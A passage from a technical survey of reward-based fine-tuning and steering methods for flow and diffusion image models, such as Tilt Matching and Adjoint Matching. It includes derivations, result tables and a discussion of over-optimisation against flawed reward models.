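| Deterministic adjoint, last 3 steps | 0.422 | 1.505 | 0.306 | 65.3 |
| Deterministic adjoint, all 20 steps | 0.382 | 1.160 | 0.262 | 345.5 |

Truncation made each update about ten times faster. It also raised the reward, even though the 20-step version follows the stated objective more closely. The 20-step version may earn less reward because errors build up over its long backward calculation, in which case it is another example of training that falls short of its optimum. The truncated models keep much more of the base distribution than DRaFT-1 and ReFL but reach a lower training reward. Because the models stopped at different rewards, part of the difference in how much they keep may only reflect how far each had moved from the base model.

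Beyler and Bach (2026) point out in *Weighted Adjoint Matching* that training only on the last time steps can still change the drift at the early ones, because one network serves all steps and the truncated loss doesn't constrain the early ones. They want control over the early steps because those determine an image's overall content.

They object to the tilted distribution itself. Suppose half the data lie in a tight cluster and half in a loose one, both centred on the horizontal axis, and the reward is $-x_2^2/2$, which favours points near the axis. Moving every point closer to the axis would increase the reward and keep half the points in each cluster. Tilting also moves probability to the tight cluster, whose points are already close. With standard deviations of 1 and 3 and $\lambda=1$, the tight cluster's share rises from 50% to 69%, however far apart the clusters are.

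Beyler and Bach keep the memoryless noise but multiply the control penalty by a weight that is high early and low late. This penalises the student more for changing an image's broad content than for changing its details. They prove that the weighting is equivalent to penalising the KL divergence over every initial stretch of the trajectory as well as the whole. On Gaussian mixtures and MNIST digits, their method gave a better trade-off between reward and balance than Adjoint Matching, without extra computation. They have not tested it on large image models, where the boundary between content and detail is less clear.

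### Robot policies

Regression onto a value gradient can also train flow-model robot policies, again with a critic as the reward. The critic scores only finished actions, and differentiating its score through the whole denoising run tends to destabilise training. *Q-VGM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the last 5 of 10 denoising steps, where a one-step prediction of the finished action is fairly accurate. It adjusts the predicted action with up to three small steps along the critic's gradient, keeping a step only if the critic's score rises. The total adjustment divided by the remaining time is the target for the change in velocity. On three tasks with a real two-armed robot, success rose from 40 of 60 trials to 59 of 60.

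*Q-Flow* (Doo, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) covers the earlier steps by training a second critic for half-denoised actions. This critic predicts the score of the action that the current policy would produce from that state, and the method adds its gradient to the usual flow-matching target. As in VGG-Flow, the value function is defined for a deterministic sampler, so neither robot method targets the tilted distribution. That matters less when the aim is one successful action. The gradient's accuracy still matters, though. When Wang and colleagues applied their late-step approximation at all ten steps, success on one set of simulated tasks fell from 99.8% to 96.2%.

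## Fine-tuning by regression on endpoint samples

The methods in this section use pairs of a noisy state and a finished sample that could have produced it. They don't need the backward pass that Adjoint Matching uses to get its regression targets, which carries the reward's gradient back along a simulated trajectory. Tilt Matching makes the pairs by generating finished samples and adding noise to them, and needs only the reward's value at each sample. Meta Flow Maps fine-tuning starts from the noisy state, draws a finished sample with a stochastic flow map, and uses the reward's gradient at that sample.

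### Weighting the ordinary training loss

The tilted drift is a reward-weighted average of the velocities of the noise–data pairs that pass through a state. Since a weighted mean minimises a weighted squared error, the simplest way to learn this drift is to repeat ordinary flow-model training with a weight on each sample:

$$\int_0^1\mathbb E\Big[e^{r(I_1)}\,\big\|\hat b_t(I_t)-\dot I_t\big\|^2\Big]dt.$$

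*Tilt Matching* (Potaptchik et al.) calls this weighted flow matching. It gives the exact answer with unlimited samples, but in a finite batch a few high-reward samples can carry nearly all the weight. *Discrete Tilt Matching* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes single-step reweighting as usually untenable, because the variance is high and the model collapses onto a narrow range of outputs.

Splitting the tilt into small steps reduces the variance, as long as each step starts with fresh samples from the current model. For $d$ independent copies of the worked Gaussian example, with the sum of the coordinates as the reward, a tilt of strength $h$ leaves an effective sample size of $e^{-h^2d}$ times the number of samples. When $d=100$, one full tilt ($h=1$) leaves a fraction of $e^{-100}$, while each of ten tilts of strength 0.1 leaves 37%. Keeping the fraction at 37% per tilt when $d=4{,}000$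 takes about 63 tilts.

### How the drift changes with the tilt

Let $a$ be the strength of the tilt so far, so that the current target is proportional to $p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{a r(x)}$, and write $b_{t,a}$ for its drift. Training starts at $a=0$ with the base drift and ends at $a=\lambda$. Write $\mathbb E_a$ for averages over noise–data pairs whose data come from the current target. Differentiating the reward-weighted average with the quotient rule gives

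$$\frac{\partial b_{t,a}(x)}{\partial a} = \mathbb E_a[\dot I_t\,r(I_1)\mid I_t=x]-b_{t,a}(x)\,\mathbb E_a[r(I_1)\mid I_t=x],$$

which is the conditional covariance of the velocity and the reward. If the pairs that pass through $x$ on their way to better samples tend to head left, a stronger tilt turns the drift left.

In the toy data of $+1$ and $-1$, with a reward of 1 at $-1$ and 0 at $+1$, the two velocities at $x=0.25$ and $t=0.5$ are $1.5$ and $-2.5$. Their covariance with the reward is $-0.79$. The base drift is $0.42$, so a single step from $a=0$ to $a=1$ gives $-0.36$, while the exact value is $-0.50$. Solving the equation in ten steps, recomputing the covariance at each step, gives $-0.49$.

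This is the same corrected drift as before. Take $b_t+\eta_t\nabla V_t$, with the reward in $V_t$ multiplied by $a$, and differentiate it with respect to $a$. The result is $\eta_t\,\nabla\mathbb E_a[r(I_1)\mid I_t=x]$. Differentiating the posterior inside that expectation turns it into

$$\eta_t\,\frac{\beta_t}{\alpha_t^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}_a\big(r(I_1),\,I_1\mid I_t=x\big).$$

At a fixed state, the velocity is a constant plus $\dot\beta_t-\dot\alpha_t\beta_t/\alpha_t$ times the endpoint, so the covariance equation has the same form with that factor in front. The two factors are equal by the definition of $\eta_t$. Both drifts start from $b_t$ and change at the same rate, so they agree at every $a$. Tilt Matching therefore has the same solution as control with memoryless noise, although its training never simulates a noisy process.

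### Explicit and implicit Tilt Matching

One level of training raises the tilt from $a$ to $a+h$:

1. Freeze the current model $b_{t,a}$ and make a copy of it, the student $\hat b_t$.
2. Generate finished samples with the frozen model's ODE, score them, and keep them in a buffer.
3. Pick a sample, a noise vector and a time, and form $I_t$ and $\dot I_t$.
4. Move the student's output at $I_t$ towards a target.
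5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the student has learned the new drift, then raise $a$ by $h$ and start the next level.

The explicit version takes an Euler step along the covariance equation. Its target is

$$b_{t,a}(I_t)+h\,r(I_1)\big(\dot I_t-b_{t,a}(I_t)\big).$$

The average of this over the pairs that pass through a state is the old drift plus $h$ times the covariance. Each level adds an error of order $h^2$, and these errors sum to order $h$ over the whole schedule.

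The error comes from stopping at the first derivative. Potaptchik and colleagues prove that the $n$th derivative of the drift with respect to $a$ is a joint cumulant, a higher-order relative of the covariance, of the velocity and $n$ copies of the reward. Estimating these one by one would be infeasible, but there is a way to include them all. The new drift is the one for which

$$\mathbb E_a\big[e^{h r(I_1)}\big(\hat b_t(x)-\dot I_t\big)\mid I_t=x\big]=0.$$

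Since the average of $\dot I_t$ is $b_{t,a}(x)$, we can split off one copy of the bracket and replace $\dot I_t$ in it with that average. This gives the implicit version's target,

$$b_{t,a}(I_t)+\big(e^{h r(I_1)}-1\big)\big(\dot I_t-\mathrm{sg}[\hat b_t(I_t)]\big).$$

The symbol sg means stop-gradient, so the training code treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The target contains the student's own output and therefore shifts during training, but for any $h$ the average update is zero only at the exact drift $b_{t,a+h}$. In the toy case, a single level with $h=1$ has its fixed point at exactly $-0.50$.

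Small steps still help the implicit version by keeping the weights even, but they don't remove errors from incomplete training. If the student has not converged when $a$ increases, the next level starts from a slightly wrong distribution, and these errors can accumulate. Potaptchik and colleagues suggest correcting them with importance weights, or with Markov chain Monte Carlo steps when the target density has a known formula.

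### Why the implicit loss has less noise

Both losses belong to a family. For any number $c$, which may depend on the state, the exact drift also satisfies

$$\mathbb E_a\big[c\,(\hat b_t-b_{t,a})+(e^{hr}-c)(\hat b_t-\dot I_t)\mid I_t=x\big]=0.$$

Setting $c=0$ gives weighted flow matching and $c=1$ gives the implicit loss. Changing $c$ changes the noise in the gradient but not its average, so the term that $c$ multiplies is a control variate.

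The proof splits the gradient's variance into two parts. The first is how much the gradient's average varies between states, which is the same for every $c$. The second is the variation among pairs that pass through the same state. As $h$ goes to zero, $e^{hr}$ goes to 1, and this second part approaches $(1-c)^2$ times the variance of the velocity at that state. It vanishes for $c=1$, while weighted flow matching keeps all of it. Weighted flow matching relearns the whole drift from noisy velocities, whereas the implicit loss takes the old drift from the frozen network and learns only the change.

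In the toy case at $x=0.25$, once the student has converged, the implicit loss has about 200 times less of this second kind of variance at $h=0.1$ and about five times less at $h=1$.

Potaptchik and colleagues state in their abstract that the variance is strictly lower than that of flow matching, but they prove this only for sufficiently small $h$. At larger $h$, it can be much higher. Subtracting 3 from both rewards in the toy case leaves the target distribution and the fixed point unchanged, but it shrinks all the weights by a factor of 20, so $c=1$ is no longer close to them. At $h=1$, the implicit loss then has nearly 100 times more variance than weighted flow matching. Centring the rewards around zero avoids this. They also derive the best $c$ for each state and show that a small extra network can learn it during training, which removes the restriction on $h$.

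### Stable Diffusion and interacting particles

Potaptchik and colleagues used the implicit loss to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward and compared the results with those from Adjoint Matching. Diversity is the DreamSim score, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and HPSv2 scores are fractions.

| Model | ImageReward | CLIPScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.187 | 0.275 | 0.257 | 0.385 |
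| Adjoint Matching, $\lambda=1$ | 0.217 | 0.275 | 0.258 | 0.383 |
| Tilt Matching, $\lambda=1$ | 0.447 | 0.279 | 0.266 | 0.338 |
| Adjoint Matching, $\lambda=100$ | 0.787 | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.336 |

The two runs at $\lambda=1$ have the same target, so their rewards should agree. A rough calculation suggests that the higher reward is closer to correct. If the rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with variance $s^2$, tilting with $\lambda=1$ raises their mean by $s^2$. Zhu and colleagues reported Best-of-$N$ ImageReward scores of 0.702 with four images and 0.896 with eight, which imply that $s$ is about 0.49 and that a single image averages 0.20, close to the base model's score in this table. The tilted distribution should then average about 0.43. Tilt Matching seems to have reached roughly the right reward, while Adjoint Matching at $\lambda=1$ probably stopped far short of its optimum.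 This is only a plausibility check, because the prompts in the two experiments may differ.

The same calculation shows that this tilt is mild. Generating two images and keeping the better one would raise the reward by about as much. A tilt this mild should not reduce diversity by 12%, so some of the reduction may come from training error.

Potaptchik and colleagues emphasise that Tilt Matching is competitive without a reward multiplier, and suggest that avoiding the reward's gradient makes it more stable. But someone who wants the highest reward at a given level of diversity would choose Adjoint Matching at $\lambda=100$, which scored 0.787 with practically the same diversity as Tilt Matching. Without a run of Tilt Matching at a larger $\lambda$, we can't tell from the table which method has the better trade-off overall.

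A second experiment is a better test of whether the method finds the right distribution, because the target density is known up to a constant. It samples configurations of particles that attract each other at a distance and repel each other up close (the Lennard-Jones potential). The starting distribution is the same system at high temperature, and the reward is the difference between the two energies. With 13 particles, Tilt Matching had an effective sample size of 51%, compared with 23% for the best competitor with a reported value. The Wasserstein distance between its energies and the true ones was 0.88, compared with 1.99 for the best competitor. With 55 particles, its lead was small (26.4 against 28.1). The method used tilt steps of 0.001 with 800 gradient updates per level, or 800,000 in all. That is manageable for the 13-particle network, which has about 45,000 parameters, but would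 take a lot of compute for an image model.

### Iterative tilting and a version for language models

*Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues, 2025) derives nearly the same method from discrete-time diffusion models. It divides the tilt into $N$ equal parts and, for each part, adds to the score $\lambda/N$ times the conditional covariance between the reward and the score of the noising step. Training estimates this covariance from one sample at a time. This is the explicit version of Tilt Matching, written for the score instead of the velocity, and it also needs only reward values.

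The method was tested on two Gaussians in the plane, centred at $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$, with the reward $4x_2$. The exact tilted distribution has the same two Gaussians, each moved up by 2.

| Number of tilts | Total time (seconds) | Negative log-likelihood | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63 | 6.48 | 1.67 |
| 50 | 157 | 6.94 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 332 | 7.23 | 2.16 |
| 200 | 645 | 6.34 | 1.59 |

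In theory, the error from the Euler steps should fall as the number of tilts rises. Here the time grew tenfold but the errors barely changed. They are also large compared with the base model's negative log-likelihood of 3.28 and squared error of 0.004 on its own distribution, which has the same shape as the target. These figures only weakly support Pachebat and colleagues' conclusion that the method recovers the target. Noise in the one-sample covariance and errors passed from one tilt to the next could both explain the large errors, and Pachebat and colleagues list reducing this variance as future work.

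Chen and colleagues extend Tilt Matching to masked diffusion language models, which start with a fully hidden text and reveal it a few tokens at a time. The network predicts probabilities for each hidden token, and these replace the drift. Reinforcement learning methods usually need the probability of a whole text, which is intractable here because the model could have revealed the tokens in exponentially many orders. Discrete Tilt Matching avoids this by tilting each token's probabilities. It generates texts with the current model, hides some of their tokens, and trains the network to predict the hidden tokens, weighting each text by $e^{hr}$. The same control variate applies, again with a proof for small $h$.

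The discrete version also guarantees that, at each level, the KL divergence from the new target to the model's distribution of finished texts is at most the loss's excess over its minimum, divided by the average weight. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuned model improved strongly on Sudoku and on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a number by arithmetic, and remained competitive with earlier methods on two sets of mathematics problems. The method suits such puzzles because their answers are either right or wrong and it needs no reward gradient.

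### Removing the ratio from the value gradient

Meta Flow Maps fine-tuning goes straight to the final tilt. Let $\Phi(\epsilon;t,x)$ be the stochastic flow map's draw from the endpoint posterior, as before. The student has to learn the base drift plus $\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla V_t$, and the value gradient in that correction is a ratio of two averages:

$$\nabla V_t(x)=\frac{\mathbb E_\epsilon\big[\nabla_x e^{r(\Phi(\epsilon;t,x))}\big]}{\mathbb E_\epsilon\big[e^{r(\Phi(\epsilon;t,x))}\big]}.$$

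If the student is trained by regression on a ratio estimated from $N$ draws, it reproduces the bias of the estimate. In the toy case, a student trained on the gradient-free estimator with four draws would learn a correction of $-0.63$ instead of $-0.92$, however long it trained. *FlashVSR+* (2026), a method for increasing video resolution, uses a ratio of this kind. It completes a noisy state several times with the teacher model and shifts the training target by the difference between the reward-weighted mean and the plain mean of the endpoints. This needs no reward gradient, but the shift is biased when there are few completions.

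In their work on Meta Flow Maps, Potaptchik and colleagues remove the bias by multiplying through by the denominator. The student is correct at $x$ exactly when

$$\mathbb E_\epsilon\Big[e^{r(\Phi)}\big(\hat b_t(x)-b_t(x)\big)-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla_x e^{r(\Phi)}\Big]=0.$$

This is a single average, so one draw gives an unbiased estimate of it. The loss that enforces the condition is

$$\int_0^1\mathbb E\,\Big\|(\hat b_t-b_t)+(e^{r(\Phi)}-1)\,\mathrm{sg}[\hat b_t-b_t]-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla_x e^{r(\Phi)}\Big\|^2dt.$$

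The gradient with respect to the student's output is twice the bracketed term in the condition above. Without the stop-gradient, the weight $e^{r}$ would enter the gradient twice, and training would converge to a different drift.

Differentiating the exponential shows that the update equals that of a simpler loss, $e^{r(\Phi)}\,\|\hat b_t-b_t-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla_x r(\Phi)\|^2$. Each draw's reward gradient, scaled by $\sigma_t^2/2$, is a target for the correction $\hat b_t-b_t$, with weight $e^{r(\Phi)}$, and the regression averages these targets over many training steps. In the worked Gaussian example at $t=0.5$, every draw gives a target of exactly 1, which is the correct value.

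### Training on states from any source

The condition applies to each state separately. For any $x$, the flow map supplies fresh endpoints from the posterior at $x$, so the correct output there doesn't depend on how $x$ was chosen. Training can therefore be off-policy. The states only need full support, meaning that every region has some chance of being sampled, because the loss doesn't constrain the output in regions that are never sampled. Potaptchik and colleagues use noised training images, which require no simulation.

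Tilt Matching is less flexible because it samples the endpoint first and then the noisy state, so the pair is correctly distributed only if the endpoint comes from the current tilted distribution. Adjoint Matching is also on-policy, but because its lean adjoints average to the value gradient only along trajectories of an optimal student.

Training on any distribution of states with full support gives the same solution, but the choice of distribution affects where a finite network makes its errors. At a state $x$, the average of $e^{r}$ over posterior draws is $e^{V_t(x)}$, so the expected gradient is proportional to $e^{V_t(x)}(\hat b_t-b^*_t)$. If the states are noised data, with density $p_t$, the combined weight is $p_t\,e^{V_t}$, which is proportional to $p^*_t$. So, on average, training on base-model states corrects errors as if the states came from the tilted model.

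But sampling causes a problem that the average doesn't show. In the Gaussian example with $\lambda=5$, the target is centred at 5, and the base model produces a value above 5 about three times in ten million, so the student would hardly ever train on the late states it visits most when generating samples. Mixing in states from the current student would help, and the loss allows this.

### What "unbiased" covers

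Potaptchik and colleagues call the objective unbiased because using a finite number of draws does not change its fixed point. This assumes that the flow map samples the exact posterior and that the base drift is exact. A trained map has errors, and the student learns those errors along with the reward.

The map's derivative also has to be well behaved. The perfect map for the toy data has a derivative of zero for almost every draw, so the loss would train the student to make no correction.

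Unbiased gradients can still be noisy. Each draw has the full weight $e^{\lambda r}$, because the tilt is not split into a sequence of small ones. If the rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the effective sample size is a fraction $e^{-\lambda^2s^2}$ of the draws. Whether $\lambda$ is large therefore depends on the reward's scale. If HPSv2 scores are expressed as fractions and have a standard deviation of, say, 0.02, $\lambda=50$ gives an effective sample size of 37% of the draws. With ImageReward and a standard deviation of 0.5, the same $\lambda$ would give a fraction of $e^{-625}$.

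The weights can also be too large in practice. An HPSv2 score of 0.28 at $\lambda=50$ gives a weight of about 1.2 million. Subtracting a constant from every reward brings the weights back to a normal range without changing the solution.

### Results for Meta Flow Maps fine-tuning

The inverse problem with three Gaussians, described earlier for steering, has an exact answer. Potaptchik and colleagues measured the distance from it with the sliced Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples using the similarities between pairs of points.

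| Method | Sliced Wasserstein distance | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.49 | 0.76 |
| Steering, gradient-based, 128 draws | 0.51 | 0.027 |
| Steering, gradient-free, 128 draws | 0.29 | 0.0064 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.20 | 0.017 |

The fine-tuned model beat gradient-based steering on both measures, even though it learned from the same kind of reward gradient. This may be because training averages over far more draws than the 128 used in steering. Compared with gradient-free steering, the fine-tuned model did better on one measure and worse on the other. It needs one network evaluation per step at sampling time, while gradient-based steering with 128 draws takes 513 units of compute.

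On ImageNet, they trained on all classes at once with HPSv2 as the reward, and gave the reward model a prompt asking for a high-quality, high-resolution photograph of the class. They tried $\lambda$ = 10, 25 and 50. Every 500 training iterations, they generated 512 images and computed the average HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore. All three scores rose steadily throughout training, although ImageReward and PickScore were not used as rewards. The fine-tuned images were more colourful and looked better, and they kept the content of the images the base model generated from the same starting noise.

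This covers far more classes than the steering experiment, which used only tabby cats. The fine-tuning loss also doesn't rescale the correction to the length of the base drift, so $\lambda$ keeps its meaning. But the experiment measured only rewards, not diversity or FID, so it is unclear how close the fine-tuned models came to the tilted distribution. It also included no comparison with Adjoint Matching or Tilt Matching.

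*WTF?!* takes the opposite approach to reducing training compute. It keeps the reward's gradient and deterministic sampling but gives up the tilted distribution, replacing the KL penalty with the optimal-transport penalty described earlier. An ordinary flow map replaces the simulated trajectory, so the reward's gradient can reach the weights without a long rollout. Because its target is different, the method does not need posterior draws or exponential weights.

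## When the reward is wrong

The reward defines the tilted distribution, so a method that reaches this target exactly also reproduces the reward's mistakes. In the earlier example, the base model makes a dull picture 90% of the time and a striking one 10% of the time, with rewards 0 and 1. If once in a million samples it also makes a garbled picture, which people dislike but the reward model scores at 3, the tilted probabilities are proportional to $0.9$, $0.1e^{\lambda}$ and $10^{-6}e^{3\lambda}$.

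| $\lambda$ | Average reward | Striking picture | Garbled picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 23% | 0.002% |
| 2.5 | 0.58 | 57% | 0.09% |
| 5 | 1.30 | 78% | 17% |
| 7.5 | 2.94 | 3% | 97% |

As $\lambda$ increases, the average reward keeps rising, but the share of striking pictures peaks at 85% near $\lambda=4.3$ and then collapses. The garbled picture becomes more likely than the striking one at $\lambda=\log(10^5)/2\approx5.8$, the log of their probability ratio divided by the gap in reward. Rarity gives only weak protection because the crossover grows with the logarithm of that ratio. If the garbled picture were a thousand times rarer, the crossover would move only to 9.2.

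An inexact sampler can be safer here. Soft Best-of-32 returns the garbled picture at most 0.003% of the time at any $\lambda$, because 32 draws hardly ever include it. Gradient methods lack this protection because they can follow the reward's gradient to samples the base model would almost never produce.

Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when the reward rises while the quality people care about falls. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes it in diffusion models trained by reinforcement learning, where diversity often collapses as well.

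Real reward models make mistakes of this kind. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images in which one had visible artefacts and the other had none. With ties counted as half, ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 68% of pairs, HPSv2 in 53% and Aesthetic Score in 42%, where chance would give 50%. They also trained Janus-Pro, an image generator that is not a flow or diffusion model, on several rewards. Training on HPSv2 gave oversaturated pictures, and every reward they tried led to distorted or duplicated objects.

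### Maximising the reward directly

ReFL and DRaFT, two of the baselines for Adjoint Matching, train the model only to raise the reward. The version of ReFL that Liu and colleagues tested makes its one-step prediction of the finished image from a randomly chosen late step.

Neither method's loss has a term that keeps the model close to the base model, which corresponds to an infinite $\lambda$. With the three pictures above, a model that fully optimized either loss would return the garbled one every time.

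In the worked Gaussian example, with base $N(0,1)$ and reward $r(x)=x$, suppose the student adds the same number $m$ to every sample. The average reward is then $m$, so its slope is always 1, and gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.01 adds 0.01 to $m$ at every step, without limit. With the KL penalty at $\lambda=1$, the objective is $m-m^2/2$, and training settles at $m=1$, where the student matches the tilted distribution exactly. Direct maximisation starting from $m=0$ passes that point after 100 steps, and its loss keeps falling at the same rate. Scaling the reward down delays when $m$ passes 1 but doesn't prevent it.

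### The Stable Diffusion 3 comparison

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with each method for 400 updates, using three random seeds. The table shows the results with Aesthetic Score as the reward. Diversity is the variance of DreamSim features within a batch of 16 images, multiplied by 100. FID compares each model's images with the base model's images for the same prompt, so it measures drift from the base model. Its values are not comparable with those in earlier sections.

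| Method | Aesthetic Score | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.99 | 23.12 | 212 |
| ReFL | 10.00 | 5.59 | 1338 |
| DRaFT | 9.54 | 7.78 | 1518 |
| Adjoint Matching | 6.87 | 22.34 | 465 |
| VGG-Flow | 8.24 | 22.12 | 375 |

ReFL reached the highest reward but lost about three quarters of the base model's diversity, while VGG-Flow lost 4%. According to Liu and colleagues, an Aesthetic Score near 9 typically means the model has completely forgotten what it learned in pretraining.

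The VGG-Flow paper warns that values at the final update do not fully capture the differences between methods, because reward trades off against the other measures and ReFL has moved much further than VGG-Flow after 400 updates. The paper therefore also compares checkpoints saved every five updates. At the same Aesthetic Score, VGG-Flow had better diversity and FID, so stopping ReFL or DRaFT earlier would not have closed the gap.

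The gap was smaller with other rewards. On HPSv2, VGG-Flow and ReFL scored almost the same (0.386 and 0.387), and VGG-Flow was more diverse (18.40 against 14.08). On PickScore, their rewards were again equal and VGG-Flow was again more diverse (20.93 against 17.71), but its FID was worse (1058 against 997).

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that measures such as FID also penalise a fine-tuned model for shifting away from the reference images, even if its outputs are just as varied. Even a model that sampled the tilted distribution perfectly would shift away from the base distribution, so FID could penalise it too.

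The comparison is good evidence that a penalty for leaving the base model helps. It is weaker evidence for targeting the tilted distribution, because VGG-Flow's deterministic control has a different optimum. Adjoint Matching does target the tilted distribution, and on HPSv2 it ended with the same diversity as ReFL (14.11) but a lower reward (0.359). The methods also used different reward multipliers on Aesthetic Score, 50,000 for VGG-Flow and 5,000 for Adjoint Matching, which may partly explain why Adjoint Matching moved so little.

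### Over-optimisation with frozen weights

Keeping the weights fixed doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang et al., 2025) uses gradient ascent on the noise that goes into the sampler to increase the reward. Tang et al. found that this sometimes produces high-reward images that the pretrained model would not generate, so they added a penalty for improbable noise.

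*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that this penalty is not enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. When darkness was the reward, DNO turned a picture of a white cat almost completely black, with no cat visible. MIRA penalises an estimate of how far the distribution of images has moved. After optimisation for Aesthetic Score on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the distance from the base model's images, measured by CMMD (a comparison of image features), was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA. People preferred MIRA's images in 80.3% of comparisons, although those images had a lower average reward. On the larger model SDXL, with HPSv2 as the reward, people preferred MIRA's images in only 55.75% of comparisons.

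Unlike DNO, gradient steering targets the tilted distribution, but it can overshoot even when the reward is correct. *Are we really tilting?* proves this for Gaussian data. In the quadratic example from the discussion of few-step guidance, with base $N(0,1)$, reward $-(x-a)^2$ and $\lambda=1$, the tilted distribution has its mean two thirds of the way to $a$ and a variance of 0.33. Steering with one posterior draw per step moves the mean 108% of the way to $a$ and leaves a variance of 0.14, even with infinitely small steps.

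The cause is the estimate of the value gradient, which with one draw averages to $\lambda$ times the gradient of the expected reward. The exact value gradient is smaller by a factor of $1+2\lambda s_t^2$, where $s_t^2$ is the variance of the endpoint posterior. When many endpoints are still possible, the exponential already gives most of the weight to those near $a$, so the state needs a smaller push.

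More draws help slowly. The paper proves that steering with $k$ draws stays within a distance of order $\sqrt{\log k}$ of the one-draw result, which matters most when that result is far from the target. It proposes dividing $\lambda$ by the missing factor instead:

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda s_t^2}.$$

In the example, the multiplier rises from one third of its full value at the start to one half at $t=0.5$ and the full value at the end. This correction is exact for a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction and takes no extra computation. For images, the user has to tune the assumed variance.

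Tests on FLUX.1-dev used deliberately crude rewards. With a reward for blueness, ordinary steering washed out a fox's orange fur, while the damped version kept the fur orange and made the sweater and background blue. With a reward for brightness in one part of the picture, ordinary steering removed a welder from the frame. These are individual pictures, so they don't show how common the failure is.

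*Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) corrects the estimate with particles. Its method, DAS, works like the Twisted Diffusion Sampler but phases in the reward gradually ("tempering") because value estimates are least reliable early in sampling.

DAS was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Aesthetic Score and PickScore as target rewards. The tests also measured diversity and held-out rewards, which are scores from reward models that had not guided the images. DAS matched or beat the fine-tuning baselines on the target rewards without losing diversity and held-out reward as they did. Guidance methods such as DPS kept diversity but raised the target reward much less. With tempering, four or eight particles were enough for DAS, but without it even 32 gave a high Aesthetic Score and a low ImageReward.

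### Safeguards for each use

A held-out reward model can provide an independent check on both uses. In fine-tuning, it can score each checkpoint to show when further training stops helping. In steering, it can score a batch of images at each setting, as Potaptchik and colleagues did on ImageNet. But using its scores to choose which images to keep makes it part of the reward, and the check is no longer independent.

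The check also works only to the extent that the two models differ. If ImageReward guides the sampler and HPSv2 does the checking, artefacts can easily get through, since HPSv2 is barely better than chance at spotting them. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter design for DNA sequences. Two predictors of the target activity were trained on separate halves of the data, one to give rewards and one to evaluate. A third model checked a different biological property, whether the DNA would be accessible in the cell.

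Lowering $\lambda$ is the most direct protection against rare, overrated samples. In steering, the user can change $\lambda$ for each image, but this has little effect if the sampler rescales every correction to a fixed length. In fine-tuning, a new value normally requires a new training run. *DeRaDiff* avoids this by adjusting the regularisation strength during sampling, after a single run. But staying close to the base model slows learning and discourages exploration of new high-reward regions, as He and colleagues note.

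A lower $\lambda$ can't fully repair a biased estimate, though. In the Gaussian example at $\lambda=5$, the tilted distribution has a variance of 0.09. One-draw steering reaches the correct mean if the user lowers the multiplier to about 0.72, but the variance is then 0.24.

Early stopping is used mainly in fine-tuning, and it is the main defence for ReFL and DRaFT. Liu and colleagues chose the images for their visual comparison from the highest-reward checkpoints that still preserved the content of the prompts. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that stopping before the collapse does not remove its causes. When a method targets the tilted distribution, early stopping also prevents it from reaching that target, so a lower $\lambda$ is the cleaner choice if training can converge. Noise optimisation can also be stopped early to limit drift, since DNO's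 drift grows with the number of iterations.

In steering, guidance can be limited to some steps as a defence against over-optimisation. The best evidence for this is that FMRG's images improved when guidance stopped early. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) also tests guidance during only the first 18 of 42 steps, but lists this setting in a comparison of computing requirements, not as a defence against over-optimisation.

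Other safeguards change the reward itself. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) trains on gradients from a smoothed reward model, so narrow peaks in the score have less influence. Hong and colleagues combined HPSv2 with an object detector. This helped only partly, because neither reliably penalises artefacts. Adding a reward for artefact-free images raised the HPSv2-trained model's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58, while its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

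### Is one use more prone to over-optimisation?

Lee and colleagues provide the closest comparison. All the methods in the table started from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used Aesthetic Score as the reward, with ImageReward held out. Diversity is the average LPIPS distance between images. DDPO is a reinforcement learning method that needs only reward values, and TDPO is a related method meant to reduce over-optimisation. Lee and colleagues' own method, DAV, fine-tunes the model on samples found by a steered search, and DAV-KL adds a penalty for diverging from the base model.

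| Method | Aesthetic Score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS (steering) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

DRaFT and DAS reached the same Aesthetic Score, but DRaFT lost diversity and most of its ImageReward, the held-out score, while DAS preserved diversity and improved ImageReward. Lee and colleagues used the last DDPO and DRaFT checkpoints before over-optimisation, but ImageReward had already fallen well below the base model's. The exact size of that fall is uncertain because DRaFT's ImageReward had a standard deviation of 0.64 across three seeds.

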